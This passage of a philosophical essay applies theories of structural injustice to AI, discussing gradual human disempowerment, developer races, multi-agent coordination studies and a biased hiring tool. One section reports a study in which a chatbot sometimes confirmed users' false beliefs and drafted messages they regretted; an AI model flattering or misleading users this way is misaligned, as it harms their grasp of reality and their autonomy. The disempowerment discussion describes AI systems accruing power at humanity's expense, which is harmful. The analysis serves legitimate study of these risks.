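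The obvious objection is that this is an injustice to the 90 workers, not to humanity. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, goes further and gives reasons to doubt that the last stage would ever come. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The owners could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax whatever AI systems did earn. On this view, gradual disempowerment would mostly lead to an extreme concentration of power among people. Everyone could still lose power even if researchers learned to make AI do what people want. The notes rate this as about a tenth as likely as such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, though this is only a guess made after a couple of days' reading.

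If the last stage did come, the owners' earlier gains could still show that there was injustice along the way, but they wouldn't explain what is unjust about a world in which the owners had lost power too. A landlord who exploits his tenants and later goes bankrupt has still exploited them, but that doesn't make his bankruptcy an injustice to him.

### People who are not yet born

The winners and losers could also live at different times. People today might get cheap services and new medicines from AI but leave their descendants, who have no vote on the matter now, with no way to influence their own society.

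The best-known objection is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on who meets whom, and when. A world that developed AI more slowly would have different jobs, cities and marriages, and after a few generations it would contain entirely different people. Someone born in 2150 into a comfortable but powerless life couldn't say that slower AI development would have been better for them, because they would never have existed.

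A structural theorist could answer that the theory is about positions rather than the particular people who fill them. Haslanger, similarly, explained why only one student could get an A without mentioning Mary. Whoever is born in 2150 will be in a position with very little influence. That shows why one future is worse than another, but someone like Estlund would still ask whom the worse future wrongs.

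A simpler answer is that many of the victims may already be alive. A girl born in 2026 will be 24 in 2050. If people lose their influence by then, she can complain that she is worse off than she would have been, so Parfit's problem doesn't arise. But she may also have inherited some of her parents' gains, which makes the line between those who gained and those who lost less clear.

### Masters without a plan

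The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a benevolent superintelligence would enslave humanity. He relies on Pettit's account of domination and compares people living under such an AI to the pets of kind owners. His argument seems to avoid the problem of comparison, since a pet is still unfree even if every other pet is in the same position.

But Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, and gradual disempowerment may not involve a master. It could involve millions of systems, each following its own instructions, none of which could do as it liked with humanity. People would then be at the mercy of a process, as farmers are at the mercy of the weather. Sparrow's argument also compares people with the AI above them, since he says that freedom requires a kind of equality. That comparison would satisfy Young's definition only if AI systems can count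 among the people whom an unjust structure empowers.

Young's earlier work is more useful here. In 1990 she described domination as a systematic limit on a group's ability to determine its own actions, a definition that doesn't require a master. Her claim that every disadvantaged group has a privileged counterpart was part of her account of oppression, not domination. If humanity couldn't change the direction of its institutions, it would be dominated in Young's sense, even if nobody was better placed.

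This looks like the best case for saying that humanity as a whole could suffer structural injustice. But nobody controls the world economy today either, so the definition may already apply to everyone. A defender would have to say that people had lost control they once had or could have kept. That argument also makes a comparison, but it compares humanity with what it could have been, which is closer to Galtung than to Young's later definition.

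### A catastrophe and nothing more

Gradual disempowerment might also be a catastrophe without being an injustice. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a permanent loss of influence could be an existential catastrophe even if people remain numerous and rich, provided the loss is severe enough to curtail humanity's future potential. An asteroid impact could do the same, and it would not be an injustice. A person can think preventing disempowerment is the world's most urgent task without having any view about structural injustice.

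Unlike an asteroid strike, humanity's disempowerment would come from arrangements that people had built, bought and voted for. Their grandchildren could ask why they carried on, and ignorance or an inability to stop would be a better excuse than profit. Even Anderson, who thinks that the world is just once everyone has done what justice requires, could blame many people if they had seen the danger and been able to avoid it. If they couldn't have avoided it, it would probably be right to call the outcome a catastrophe rather than an injustice.

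### Can anyone stop the race?

Companies and states are racing to build more capable AI. McKeown would ask whether powerful agents intend the resulting harm, whether they can foresee it and whether they can prevent it.

Presumably no company wants humanity to lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the prospect of future profits gives AI companies an incentive to oppose some regulation, but a company that did so would be aiming at those profits.

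Developers can certainly foresee the danger. Two employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote a 2026 study of disempowerment with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors. This does not prove that the danger is real, but no leading company could later claim that nobody had thought of it.

It is much harder to say whether anyone could prevent the harm. The text for Jude Browne's Cambridge course, *AI, Structural Injustice & Political Responsibility*, opens with a 2023 passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. He says that many researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because they think they "can't unilaterally stop the forward plunge", since others would continue if they quit. Yudkowsky calls this "a stupid state of affairs" and wants the rest of humanity to help the industry out of it.

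If Yudkowsky has described them correctly, the researchers are much like the landlords and agents in Sandy's story, in that replacing one of them would change nothing. But there are far fewer researchers than people in a housing market. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few dozen people control the leading companies and states, and that they could probably reach an agreement because they face the same choice repeatedly.

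Suppose two companies each gain 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. A company that breaks an agreement to hold back gains 5 in the first year, and then 1 a year once its rival responds, for a total of 7 after three years. If both had kept the agreement, each would have 9. Both companies therefore do better by holding back, provided each can see what the other is doing. But if a year's head start gave a company a permanent lead worth 5 points a year, breaking the agreement would give it 15 over the same three years. People who expect AI to speed up its own development tend to think the real race is more like this second case.

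McKeown's categories don't fit the race well. No company could end it alone, and perhaps no state could, but the American and Chinese governments together might. That makes the harm avoidable only if "powerful agents" can mean several agents acting together. It seems reasonable to read the term that way, at least when there are so few of them, since otherwise any two agents responsible for a harm could each excuse themselves by blaming the other.

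But ending the race between developers might not be enough. Millions of employers, officials and customers decide how to use the AI that already exists, and there are too many of them to negotiate an agreement together. An agreement between two governments could slow the development of better AI systems and still leave companies with strong reasons to replace staff with existing systems.

### Who is in charge of a conversation?

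Researchers can't yet observe humanity losing its influence, but they can study what happens to individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Douglas and Duvenaud co-authored, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

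Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about forests, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard for a four-level scale.

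About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Usually the chatbot agreed with something the user already believed, such as that the government was spying on them. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

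Signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief, rather than only being at risk of it, appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. The rates could also be quite different for other companies' chatbots.

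Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, though people who rate conversations aren't typical users and the mix of raters may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which could be a problem if companies train their models to earn good ratings. But when the researchers tested a standard program that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

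This is useful evidence about a different problem. Someone can be misled by a chatbot and still have a job and a vote, or see the world clearly and have no power to change it. The researchers suggest a connection between the two problems: teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if the people in these teams mostly defer to the AI, more and more of the world's work will reflect values that nobody holds. The conversations don't show whether this is happening.

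### One agent each, or one for everybody

Another experiment tested whether AI agents that each serve their own user can produce a bad result for the group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 simulated scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource, and tested up to five leading models on them. In some runs a single agent served everyone, while in others each person had their own agent, and the agents could usually message each other.

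The groups did worse with separate agents in all four settings. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent. In the larger teams, many agents never did anything. In another setting, people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a special request. The request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often completed the order before seeing the message.

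This harm largely meets the test for a structural cause. It persisted when the researchers put different models in the same positions, and changing the rules often removed it. In a simulated clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from about 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. But some of the trouble came at least partly from poor work by individual agents, such as ordering dinner before reading their messages.

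Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict over scarce resources, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary life. No one in them lost influence permanently, either. But the results could increase a reader's worry, because the arrangement that served the group best was often a single agent that knew everyone's affairs and decided whose task had to wait. If a city put such an agent in charge of its hospitals and housing, people might get better service but have less control.

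### The decline of the aristocracy

Losing relative power isn't always bad. In response to Kulveit's (2025) forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Matthew Barnett compared humanity with the European aristocracy. The industrial revolution greatly reduced aristocrats' influence, but many of them lived as well as before, and almost everyone else was better off. People might similarly grow richer by trading with AI systems more powerful than themselves. Barnett added that if AI systems can have interests, those interests should count too.

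Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have left to trade if machines did everything better. Barnett answered that people could live off their property, as retirees do, and that the law would protect it. Turner doubted that laws could bind superintelligent AI, since chimpanzees couldn't have used a law to keep humans out of their forests. He also thought AI systems would earn more on their capital than people would.

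Suppose people own 90 per cent of the world's capital and AI systems own 10 per cent. Both reinvest everything, with people earning 5 per cent a year and AI systems earning 10 per cent. After a century, people are about 130 times richer, but their share has fallen to about 8 per cent. Barnett could say this is a wonderful outcome. Kulveit and colleagues could say people would have to compete with much richer AI systems for the same land and energy, so they may not be able to buy 130 times as much. And if people could hire AI to invest for them, their returns might never fall behind those of AI systems.

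Barnett's comparison shows that a group can lose power without suffering an injustice. The aristocrats had no better claim to rule than anyone else. In a democracy they kept the same vote as their former tenants, but humans might not keep even that. The comparison also depends on somebody benefiting from the change. If AI systems have no experiences, they can't benefit from gaining power as the tenants did.

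### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out politics. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. In both, he says, feedback only makes things worse, and people mostly watch. But people have often resisted new machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

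He also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States mostly leaves companies alone. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness seems unlikely. People may even react so strongly to the prospect of superhuman AI that they change its course before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". If it happens, a warning like *Gradual Disempowerment* could help prevent the outcome it describes.

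This is a good criticism of any version of the hypothesis in which nobody fights back, but it is less effective against Kulveit and colleagues' reasons for thinking that resistance would get harder. The writers' strike was a threat because the studios needed writers. Employers would lose nothing if workers they didn't need went on strike, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a riot. The machine-breakers' effect was short-lived even though their employers still needed workers. Jedlička accepts that a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt came, and by then it might be too late.

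### Who loses first

Jedlička expects AI to divide people into those who depend on it for a living and those it has pushed aside. The word "humanity" can hide this division. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a single number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has half the influence they could have, or that half of people have all of theirs and the rest have none. The paper acknowledges that someone has to judge whose interests count, but the number can't show that judgment.

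Even in a small experiment, an average can hide unequal outcomes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the overall average was lower than with agents alone, but the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. If each agent had been driving someone to work, those passengers would have arrived much later than the people who chose for themselves.

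Kulveit and colleagues assume at the outset that institutions serve human interests fairly well. But *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that Young thought the existing global economy already involved structural injustice, which means that many people have little influence to lose. Kulveit and colleagues' example of relative disempowerment is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who remain marginal in the states around them. These peoples lost their power because other people took their land, not through a process that harmed everyone equally.

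The order in which people lose their influence also affects whether anyone can stop the process. If AI replaces call-centre workers ten years before it replaces engineers, the engineers can still strike or vote on the call-centre workers' behalf, and their employers will still have to listen. But the engineers may see no need to act, since they will probably still be doing well.

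## Responsibility without blame, and its critics

Engineers who keep their jobs while AI replaces call-centre workers haven't wronged anyone, so it isn't obvious that they have to do anything about it. Young faced the same problem with the people whose ordinary decisions together put Sandy at risk of homelessness. She thought they were all responsible for changing the housing market, although none of them deserved blame for the shortage as a whole.

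### Why Young doesn't look for a culprit

People usually assign responsibility for a harm using what Young calls the liability model. They ask who caused the harm, and whether that person acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. If so, they can blame the person and demand punishment or compensation. Young includes strict liability in this model because it also traces a harm to an agent, even though it can make a company pay for a harm it did not intend and could not have controlled.

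She would keep the liability model for some cases. Banks that refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods and landlords who neglect their buildings should, she says, face blame and punishment. But the model works badly for a housing shortage. Nobody can tell which purchases of renovated apartments led Sandy's landlord to sell. The model also treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. A court can order a thief to return a bicycle, but in Sandy's case the normal state of the market needs to change. And convicting one suspect usually clears the others, but in a housing shortage the others are still contributing to the problem.

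Young also had a practical reason for separating responsibility from blame. People tend to answer an accusation with excuses or by accusing someone else, which makes it harder for a campaign to get their help.

Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, reply that Young's picture of liability is too crude. In her 2011 book, she says that a person is liable only if the harm would have been smaller, or wouldn't have happened, without them. Courts often reject this requirement. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires merge. The house would still have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire, but both women are liable.

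A shopper isn't quite like Alice, since no single shopper could keep a factory running. Barry and Ferracioli also mention a legal test that covers this case, under which people contribute to a harm if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause it. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 orders to stay open and gets 1,500. It could lose any one order and survive. But each order belongs to many groups of exactly 1,000, each just enough to keep the factory open, so every shopper contributed.

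Finding one culprit doesn't clear the others. If a factory owner keeps dangerous machinery because clothing companies press her for lower prices and faster delivery, both she and the companies are liable for the injuries. Barry and Ferracioli would ask everyone who helps to sustain unjust economic rules to share the burden of reform, provided these people could find out which reforms would help and wouldn't have to sacrifice too much. They also doubt that blame discourages people from acting. Blaming Nike for sweatshop labour helped campaigners mobilise ordinary shoppers, who didn't conclude that they had no responsibility themselves.

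This is a good defence of the liability model against the charge that it excuses ordinary people. But a version this broad covers nearly everyone Young had in mind, and their duty under it is mostly to help with reform, as she also argued. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether people's past conduct should affect how much they owe now.

### The social connection model

Young called her alternative "political responsibility" in 2003 and later developed it as the social connection model. In this model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is more specific than a general duty to relieve suffering because it depends on a person's connection to the injustice.

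This responsibility is forward-looking. Reformers still need to study the past, for instance to learn why the highways run where they do, but they study it to find out what to change. People also have a lot of discretion in how they meet the responsibility. In Young's usage, a duty specifies what someone must do, while a responsibility specifies only a goal, and people judge for themselves how to reach it.

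Young takes the idea of shared responsibility from the philosopher Larry May. Each person bears a shared responsibility individually, though people can meet it only by acting together. This differs from a company's responsibility for an oil spill, which the company can bear even if none of its employees does. Young calls shared responsibility "political" in the philosopher Hannah Arendt's sense, which covers any public action that people organise jointly, such as forming a tenants' union or pressing for a new law. A well-off renter in Sandy's neighbourhood would begin to meet her responsibility by joining a campaign for public housing, but not by feeling guilty and moving out.

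Young also offered four guides to help people decide what to do. In 2003 they were connection, power, privilege and interest. *What is My Role in Changing the System?* (Zheng, 2018) summarises her 2011 list, which replaces connection with "collective ability".

- **Power:** People and organisations should concentrate on the structures they can influence most. Since powerful people often like things as they are, those with less power should put pressure on them.
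- **Privilege:** An affluent home buyer may have little power over the market, but can change her habits and support other people's efforts without serious hardship.
- **Interest:** People who suffer from an injustice have the most to gain from ending it, and often know best how a reform would work in practice.
- **Collective ability:** A union, church or student group that already exists can act sooner than strangers who would first have to organise.

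### When doing nothing becomes a fault

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubts that anyone can separate responsibility from blame in this way. She argues, as Erck explains in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, that if people really have a responsibility to correct an injustice and don't take it up, they are guilty of something. If a well-off renter learns about the housing shortage in 2010, agrees that she shares responsibility for it, and does nothing for ten years, it seems fair to blame her.

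Barry and Ferracioli add that if the model ignores a person's past conduct, she has little reason to act, because she will owe no more after ten idle years than she did at the start. Ignoring past conduct could also be unfair to those who behaved better. A country that has wasted its money on weapons could plead poverty and leave more careful countries to pay for better working conditions.

Young could reply that the renter deserves blame for neglecting her responsibility but not for causing the shortage. Barry and Ferracioli think that this would bring Young much closer to the liability model. It would, but the concession seems worth making, because someone who had campaigned for those ten years would be blameless even if the shortage were as bad as ever. The drawback is practical, since warning the renter that she will deserve blame if she does nothing may make her as defensive as an accusation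 would.

McKeown argues that powerful agents are already morally responsible for avoidable and deliberate injustices, while ordinary people have only a political responsibility. Marin reports that Nuti draws a similar line and would blame states, which have a built-in capacity to influence social structures, but not individuals, whose own contribution is almost nothing.

Young meant her model to supplement the liability model, so she could accept much of this. She worried that a campaign against a few culprits would let everyone else feel absolved. The campaign against Nike suggests that this need not happen, at least when people own the culprit's products.

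### Connected to everything

Almost everybody is connected to many injustices through their clothes, food, housing and savings. Someone who gave two hours a week to each of thirty injustices would spend sixty hours a week on them. Young anticipated the objection that this is too demanding. She answered that people have more responsibility for widespread, lasting violations of basic rights than for lesser wrongs, and that her guides can help them choose among the rest. Nobody has to fix a structure alone, either.

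Zheng points out that the guides still leave open how much time, effort or money a person owes. One member of a tenants' union might give it an evening a month and another might give up her career for it, and neither could learn from Young whether she had done enough. Young would probably say that this is for them to judge. That is reasonable for people who are trying, but it makes Nussbaum's objection harder to answer, because without some minimum it is difficult to say when a person has failed.

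### What should anyone actually do?

In a passage that Erck quotes, Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald say that Young wanted an account that would work despite uncertainty about who had caused what. Robert Goodin and Barry later criticized her on this point, calling her appeal an invitation to a "quite-probably-quixotic quest". They argue that if an injustice is too tangled for anyone to trace its causes, it may be just as hard to see how to end it. People need a shared plan as well as a shared goal, they say, and following a movement's leaders won't help if the leaders are equally confused.

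Young admitted that the chances of significant change are usually slim, and wrote that "no philosophy can tell actors just what we ought to do". That is unsurprising, since whether rent control or more building would help Sandy depends on facts about her city. But Young also said that her guides would help people reason about action, and Erck argues that they mostly don't. Privilege gives someone a reason to act but no guidance on how. Power and collective ability are useful guides only to people who already know how to act, because nobody can tell who has the power to end an injustice without knowing what keeps it going.

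Erck therefore adds a requirement to take responsibility "responsibly". Before acting, people should make a reasonable effort to find out what causes the injustice, consider rival explanations and be able to defend the one they choose. A doctor whose patient is losing hair because of lupus should treat the lupus instead of prescribing something to make hair grow. Campaigners who make things worse because they were too lazy or dogmatic to investigate have failed in their responsibility, however good their intentions. The addition is sensible and doesn't require certainty, so two housing campaigners could study the same evidence, back different reforms and both act responsibly.

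### Responsibilities of the victims

Sandy rents and shops like everyone else, so on Young's model she shares responsibility for the structure that harms her. Young thought victims should often take the lead in changing it, which looks unfair to a woman who already spends more than three hours a day on the bus. The writer Audre Lorde complained similarly that people expect Black people to educate white people and women to educate men, which drains energy they could use for themselves.

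Jugov and Ypi (2019), in *Structural injustice, epistemic opacity, and the responsibilities of the oppressed*, accept that such burdens matter, but think it would also be a mistake to treat victims as people who can't act. They resolve this by making victims' responsibilities depend on how well the victims understand their situation.

A union leader who knows that low pay results from unjust rules should help to organise the workers and identify the rules that need changing. An immigrant worker who thinks his only problem is a nasty boss can't be expected to do that, but he should speak up about how the boss treats him, perhaps to friends, so that others can notice a pattern. People who see that they suffer an injustice but misunderstand its cause have a responsibility between these two. If they blame their country's poverty entirely on corrupt politicians, they should work with others against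 the corruption, and may then discover the influence of colonial history or international rules.

Jugov and Ypi also discuss a successful female academic who agrees that universities are unjust to women but thinks she is an exception. They say she should compare her experience with that of others, and may realise, for example, that she chooses her clothes more carefully than her male colleagues have to. This is fair advice, but they also insist that structural oppression must affect every member of a disadvantaged group, so on their view she cannot be right that she is an exception.

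A person's responsibilities depend on what she would have to sacrifice as well as on what she understands. Organising against racism would have required far greater sacrifices from a Black person in the slave-holding South than it would today, and Jugov and Ypi say that nobody may demand sacrifices without considering how great they would be. They also don't think anyone should enforce these responsibilities. These limits make their account humane, but it has the awkward result that a worker who takes the trouble to understand her situation acquires more responsibilities than one who doesn't.

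### Doing one's job well

Young looked for responsibilities that people have in addition to their ordinary jobs. Zheng thinks that people should fight injustice as part of those jobs and their other social roles. A social role is a set of expectations that comes with a person's relationships, such as a teacher's relationships with students, parents and the head of the school. Other people maintain these expectations through praise, complaints and other sanctions.

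On Young's model, people are responsible because their actions help cause injustice, so someone might deny responsibility by arguing that her own actions make no difference. Zheng replies that an unjust structure consists partly of people performing their roles, so anyone who performs one is accountable for the structure, whether or not she could have changed the outcome.

Roles never specify everything, so each teacher needs some idea of what a good teacher would do, which Zheng calls a role-ideal. A good teacher will ask what affects her students' ability to learn, which can easily lead her to ask about poverty. Parents choosing a school can visit neighbourhoods they would otherwise have ignored. If professors sign an open letter, a dean who already agrees with them will find it easier to act. Each of these people pushes the boundaries of a role and slightly changes what others expect.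 Large changes usually need a crisis as well, but Zheng thinks many small changes can prepare the way for them.

This gives clearer guidance than Young's model. A teacher should think about her syllabus, and can leave others to test the evidence from unsolved rape cases. It also suggests how to hold people to account without blaming them. A school can require a teacher to choose more varied readings, even if nobody thinks the old list was her fault.

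One person may think a good landlord keeps rents affordable, while another thinks he gets the best return for his family. Zheng says that a theory of responsibility doesn't have to settle such disputes, only to make people face them. Some roles are unjust in themselves, and Zheng suggests that a good slave-owner might be one who works to abolish slave-owning. It would be more natural to call him a good man and a bad slave-owner, which suggests that some of our standards don't come from our roles.

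### Acting out of line

Marin thinks Young explained injustice by people's positions in a social structure but overlooked those positions when she turned to action. Marin argues that campaigners' social positions give them power, whereas Young describes campaigners persuading each other as fellow citizens, as if their positions gave them none. For example, American students who campaigned against sweatshops in the late 1990s succeeded partly because people saw college students as respectable and knowledgeable. Young used the same campaign as an example of collective ability, because the students could work through their universities.

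Marin therefore proposes that people have a "structural responsibility" to act in ways that aren't expected of someone in their position in the structure. Her main example is the campaign for "wages for housework", led by feminists such as Silvia Federici. The campaigners argued that employers benefited from cooking and childcare they didn't pay for, and that women did this work because everyone regarded it as love. Demanding a wage meant treating it as work, which a person can refuse to do. The demand could have this effect even if nobody ever paid.

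A structural position is broader than a role. The position of women results from what they do in many roles, such as mother, employee and neighbour, so a challenge to it can spread from one setting to another. Marin doubts that Zheng's small changes will spread like this. For instance, parents have come to share childcare more equally, but society still expects families to provide most care privately.

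Marin also says that what an action means depends on how other people interpret it. A woman who stops cooking may hope to challenge capitalism, but her neighbours may just think she is a bad wife. Marin would answer that the responsibility falls on women as a group, and that their position would start to change if most of them refused. That is plausible, but getting them to refuse together would require the public persuasion that Young emphasised.

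Hayward gives another reason for disruption in *Responsibility and ignorance*. Young hoped to change how privileged people understand their responsibilities. Hayward draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that white people have motives to remain ignorant of racial injustice. If that is right, explaining the injustice to them may achieve little until a protest makes it hard to ignore.

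### Why the privileged owe more

Suppose two residents of Sandy's city have the same free time and the same talent for organising, but one owns apartments and the other rents. Many people would expect more of the owner. In *Structural Injustice and the Duties of the Privileged*, Kapelner (2021) argues that privileged people owe more because their positions put others in constant danger of domination. Kapelner rejects two common explanations, that privileged people owe reparation and that they owe restitution.

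This resembles Pettit's objection to the kindly master. The owner may never have raised a rent, but she has the power to do so. If she gave all her profits to charity, she would no longer gain from the shortage, but her tenants would be no safer from eviction. Kapelner's account therefore seems to favour changes that limit her power, such as secure leases. The account fits a landlord better than someone who buys cheap clothes, since no single shopper can do much to a factory worker.

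Gädeke also thinks that people who fight domination must pay attention to positions of power, or they can reproduce domination in the name of justice. If a group of rich donors decided which housing reforms Sandy needed, she might get a better apartment but would still depend on their goodwill. Young's guides can conflict in such a case, because the donors' power is a reason for them to take charge, while Sandy's interest in the reforms is a reason for them to listen to her.

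### Three verdicts on a sweatshirt

Suppose a university sells 20,000 sweatshirts a year at $40 each. Rina, who works in an overseas factory, earns 50 cents for each one she sews. Doubling that rate would cost about $10,000 a year, or just over 1 per cent of sales. Dana, a student, bought a sweatshirt last year, and Mark manages the university's purchasing.

Dana reads about the factory and stops buying the sweatshirts. On Young's model this isn't enough, because she hasn't joined with anyone to change how the industry works. Her connection to this factory is weaker now, though she probably owns other clothes from similar places. On Zheng's model, she is as accountable as before, because she is still a student and can raise the matter with the university. Marin would presumably say that shopping elsewhere is just what a dissatisfied customer is expected to do in a market, and that Dana could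 do more with the respect people give students, such as by helping to disrupt the university's sales.

Without consulting anyone, Mark adds a clause to the contract that requires the higher rate. He is a model employee by Zheng's standard, because he has come to see workers' pay as part of doing his job well. Young would welcome his use of power but would want him to work with other buyers, since one university's contract won't change the industry. Marin would object that the clause improves a purchasing practice but doesn't change the larger structure, in which poor countries sew cheaply for rich ones.

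The models also differ on why Rina should act. For Young, she shares responsibility because she takes part in the system, and her strong interest in changing it is a reason for her to help lead. Zheng suggests that a good low-wage worker may be one who organises her colleagues to demand better conditions. For Marin, Rina's responsibility comes from a power that Dana and Mark lack. The factory depends on workers like her to accept low pay quietly, and it can't easily carry on if enough of them refuse. But Rina could lose her job if she goes on strike, whereas the clause requires very little sacrifice from Mark.

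Mark cannot use any of the models to determine whether his clause will work. The supplier might pay Rina more, or it might move the order to a factory that keeps false pay records. Erck would expect him to find out which was more likely before signing the contract, and Rina would be a good person to ask.

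## What the theory asks of companies, governments, workers and users

Young's four guides (power, privilege, interest and collective ability) set no minimum for what a person owes. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown, Browne develops the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman's passing suggestion that responsibility for structural injustice is an "imperfect duty". Giving to charity is the usual example. Nobody has to give to a particular cause on a particular day, but a well-off person who never gives anything has done wrong.

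Browne thinks people should work out what they could change from their own position and then do some of it, though for some people that will be little or nothing. People fail this standard if they never consider the question or always find a reason not to act. The standard seems workable for individuals, but it is too lenient for a company that could end a harm quickly.

### Who should do what about a biased hiring tool

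Suppose researchers have published figures showing that, under the vendor's career-gap penalty, 220 of every 1,000 qualified women reach recruiters at hundreds of employers, compared with 280 of every 1,000 qualified men.

The vendor has the most power. It should compare the results for men and women before it sells a model and after each update, remove the penalty, and tell its customers what it found. Discrimination law already requires much of this, so Young's theory adds little until the penalty is gone. Women would then reach recruiters as often as men, but four times as many women as men would still have career gaps. Lin and Chen think AI fairness should mean pursuing a more just social structure. The vendor's records could show legislators how long parents take to find work again. Refusing to share even anonymous totals would be a political failure, though a court could hardly punish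 it.

An engineer at the company can run the comparison, put the result in writing and ask her colleagues to sign it, since a manager can ignore one worried engineer more easily than twelve. She may be risking her job. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects only whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), so she would have to rely on ordinary employment law. Nobody could reasonably demand that she resign, but she would fail in her responsibility if she saw the figures and told no one.

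An employer should ask for the figures before it buys the tool, and it can have a recruiter read applications from people with gaps in their work history, whatever their scores. It fails in its responsibility if it simply accepts the vendor's assurances. In the lawsuit against Workday, the company says its customers made the decisions, and a customer could as easily say it relied on Workday. Under Young's guides, both should act, whichever one a court holds liable.

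A regulator is in the best position to see what happens to the same applicant at many employers. Under a common American rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's is a warning sign. Here women's rate is 79 per cent of men's. If the vendor softened the penalty so that 12 per cent of qualified people with gaps went forward instead of 10, the model would forward 228 women and 282 men, and the ratio would rise to 81 per cent. Every employer could then pass its own audit, but the tool would still turn away 88 per cent of qualified people with gaps wherever they applied. The regulator should therefore collect and compare results from all the employers, rather than wait for complaints from people who can't see the pattern. Some countries would first have to decide which regulator has this job. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a UK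 Parliament committee that Britain has no regulator for AI in recruitment.

Lisa, who has a two-year gap in her work history, has the strongest interest in change but also the least time to work for it. Jugov and Ypi would ask little of her while she thinks she has just been unlucky. Once she has read the comparison, she could tell other parents about it and join a campaign or lawsuit if she can. It would be harsh to say she had failed if she spent the time looking for work instead.

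Larry is an ordinary user of the same job sites. He gets interviews partly because the tool removes some of his competitors, which is a privilege even though he did nothing to get it. He can ask how his own employer's software treats career gaps, or support a union that raises the matter, while giving up almost nothing. If he knows about the penalty for years and never does anything like this, he has failed too.

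### Giving reasons

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) adds that people owe reasons to those their actions affect. If Lisa asks an employer why her gap counted against her, "the software ranked you low" doesn't answer the question. Having a recruiter make the final decision may not help. Buddeberg says a human check works only if the person understands the system, can weigh the moral and legal issues, and has enough time. If nobody understands why the software reached its result, the recruiter can explain only why the company uses it.

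Buddeberg combines Young's theory with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel thought that everyone who can take part in public argument shares responsibility for discovering problems and making sure that somebody has the task of solving them. Before the researchers compared men and women, checking for a career-gap penalty may not have been anyone's job. On Apel's view, that was already everyone's problem, and this explains what went wrong better than blaming a careless employee would.

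The same responsibility extends to the rules themselves. European law, for example, tries to protect fundamental rights and promote innovation, and Buddeberg wants citizens to keep asking which should come first. But this depends on open public debate, and Buddeberg also thinks AI companies increasingly control that debate through the platforms they own. Buddeberg replies that the duty to oppose injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. That may be true, but it doesn't much help campaigners choose between methods such as public debate and lawsuits.

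### Browne's public bodies

In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025), Browne argues that only the state can coordinate changes on a scale large enough to deal with harms that nobody can trace, but that governments often regulate in industry's favour. This can happen without any official being corrupt. In *The Regulatory Gift*, Browne uses the term "regulatory gift" for a reform that openly reshapes a regulator to suit the companies it regulates, while the government presents the change as good for the public.

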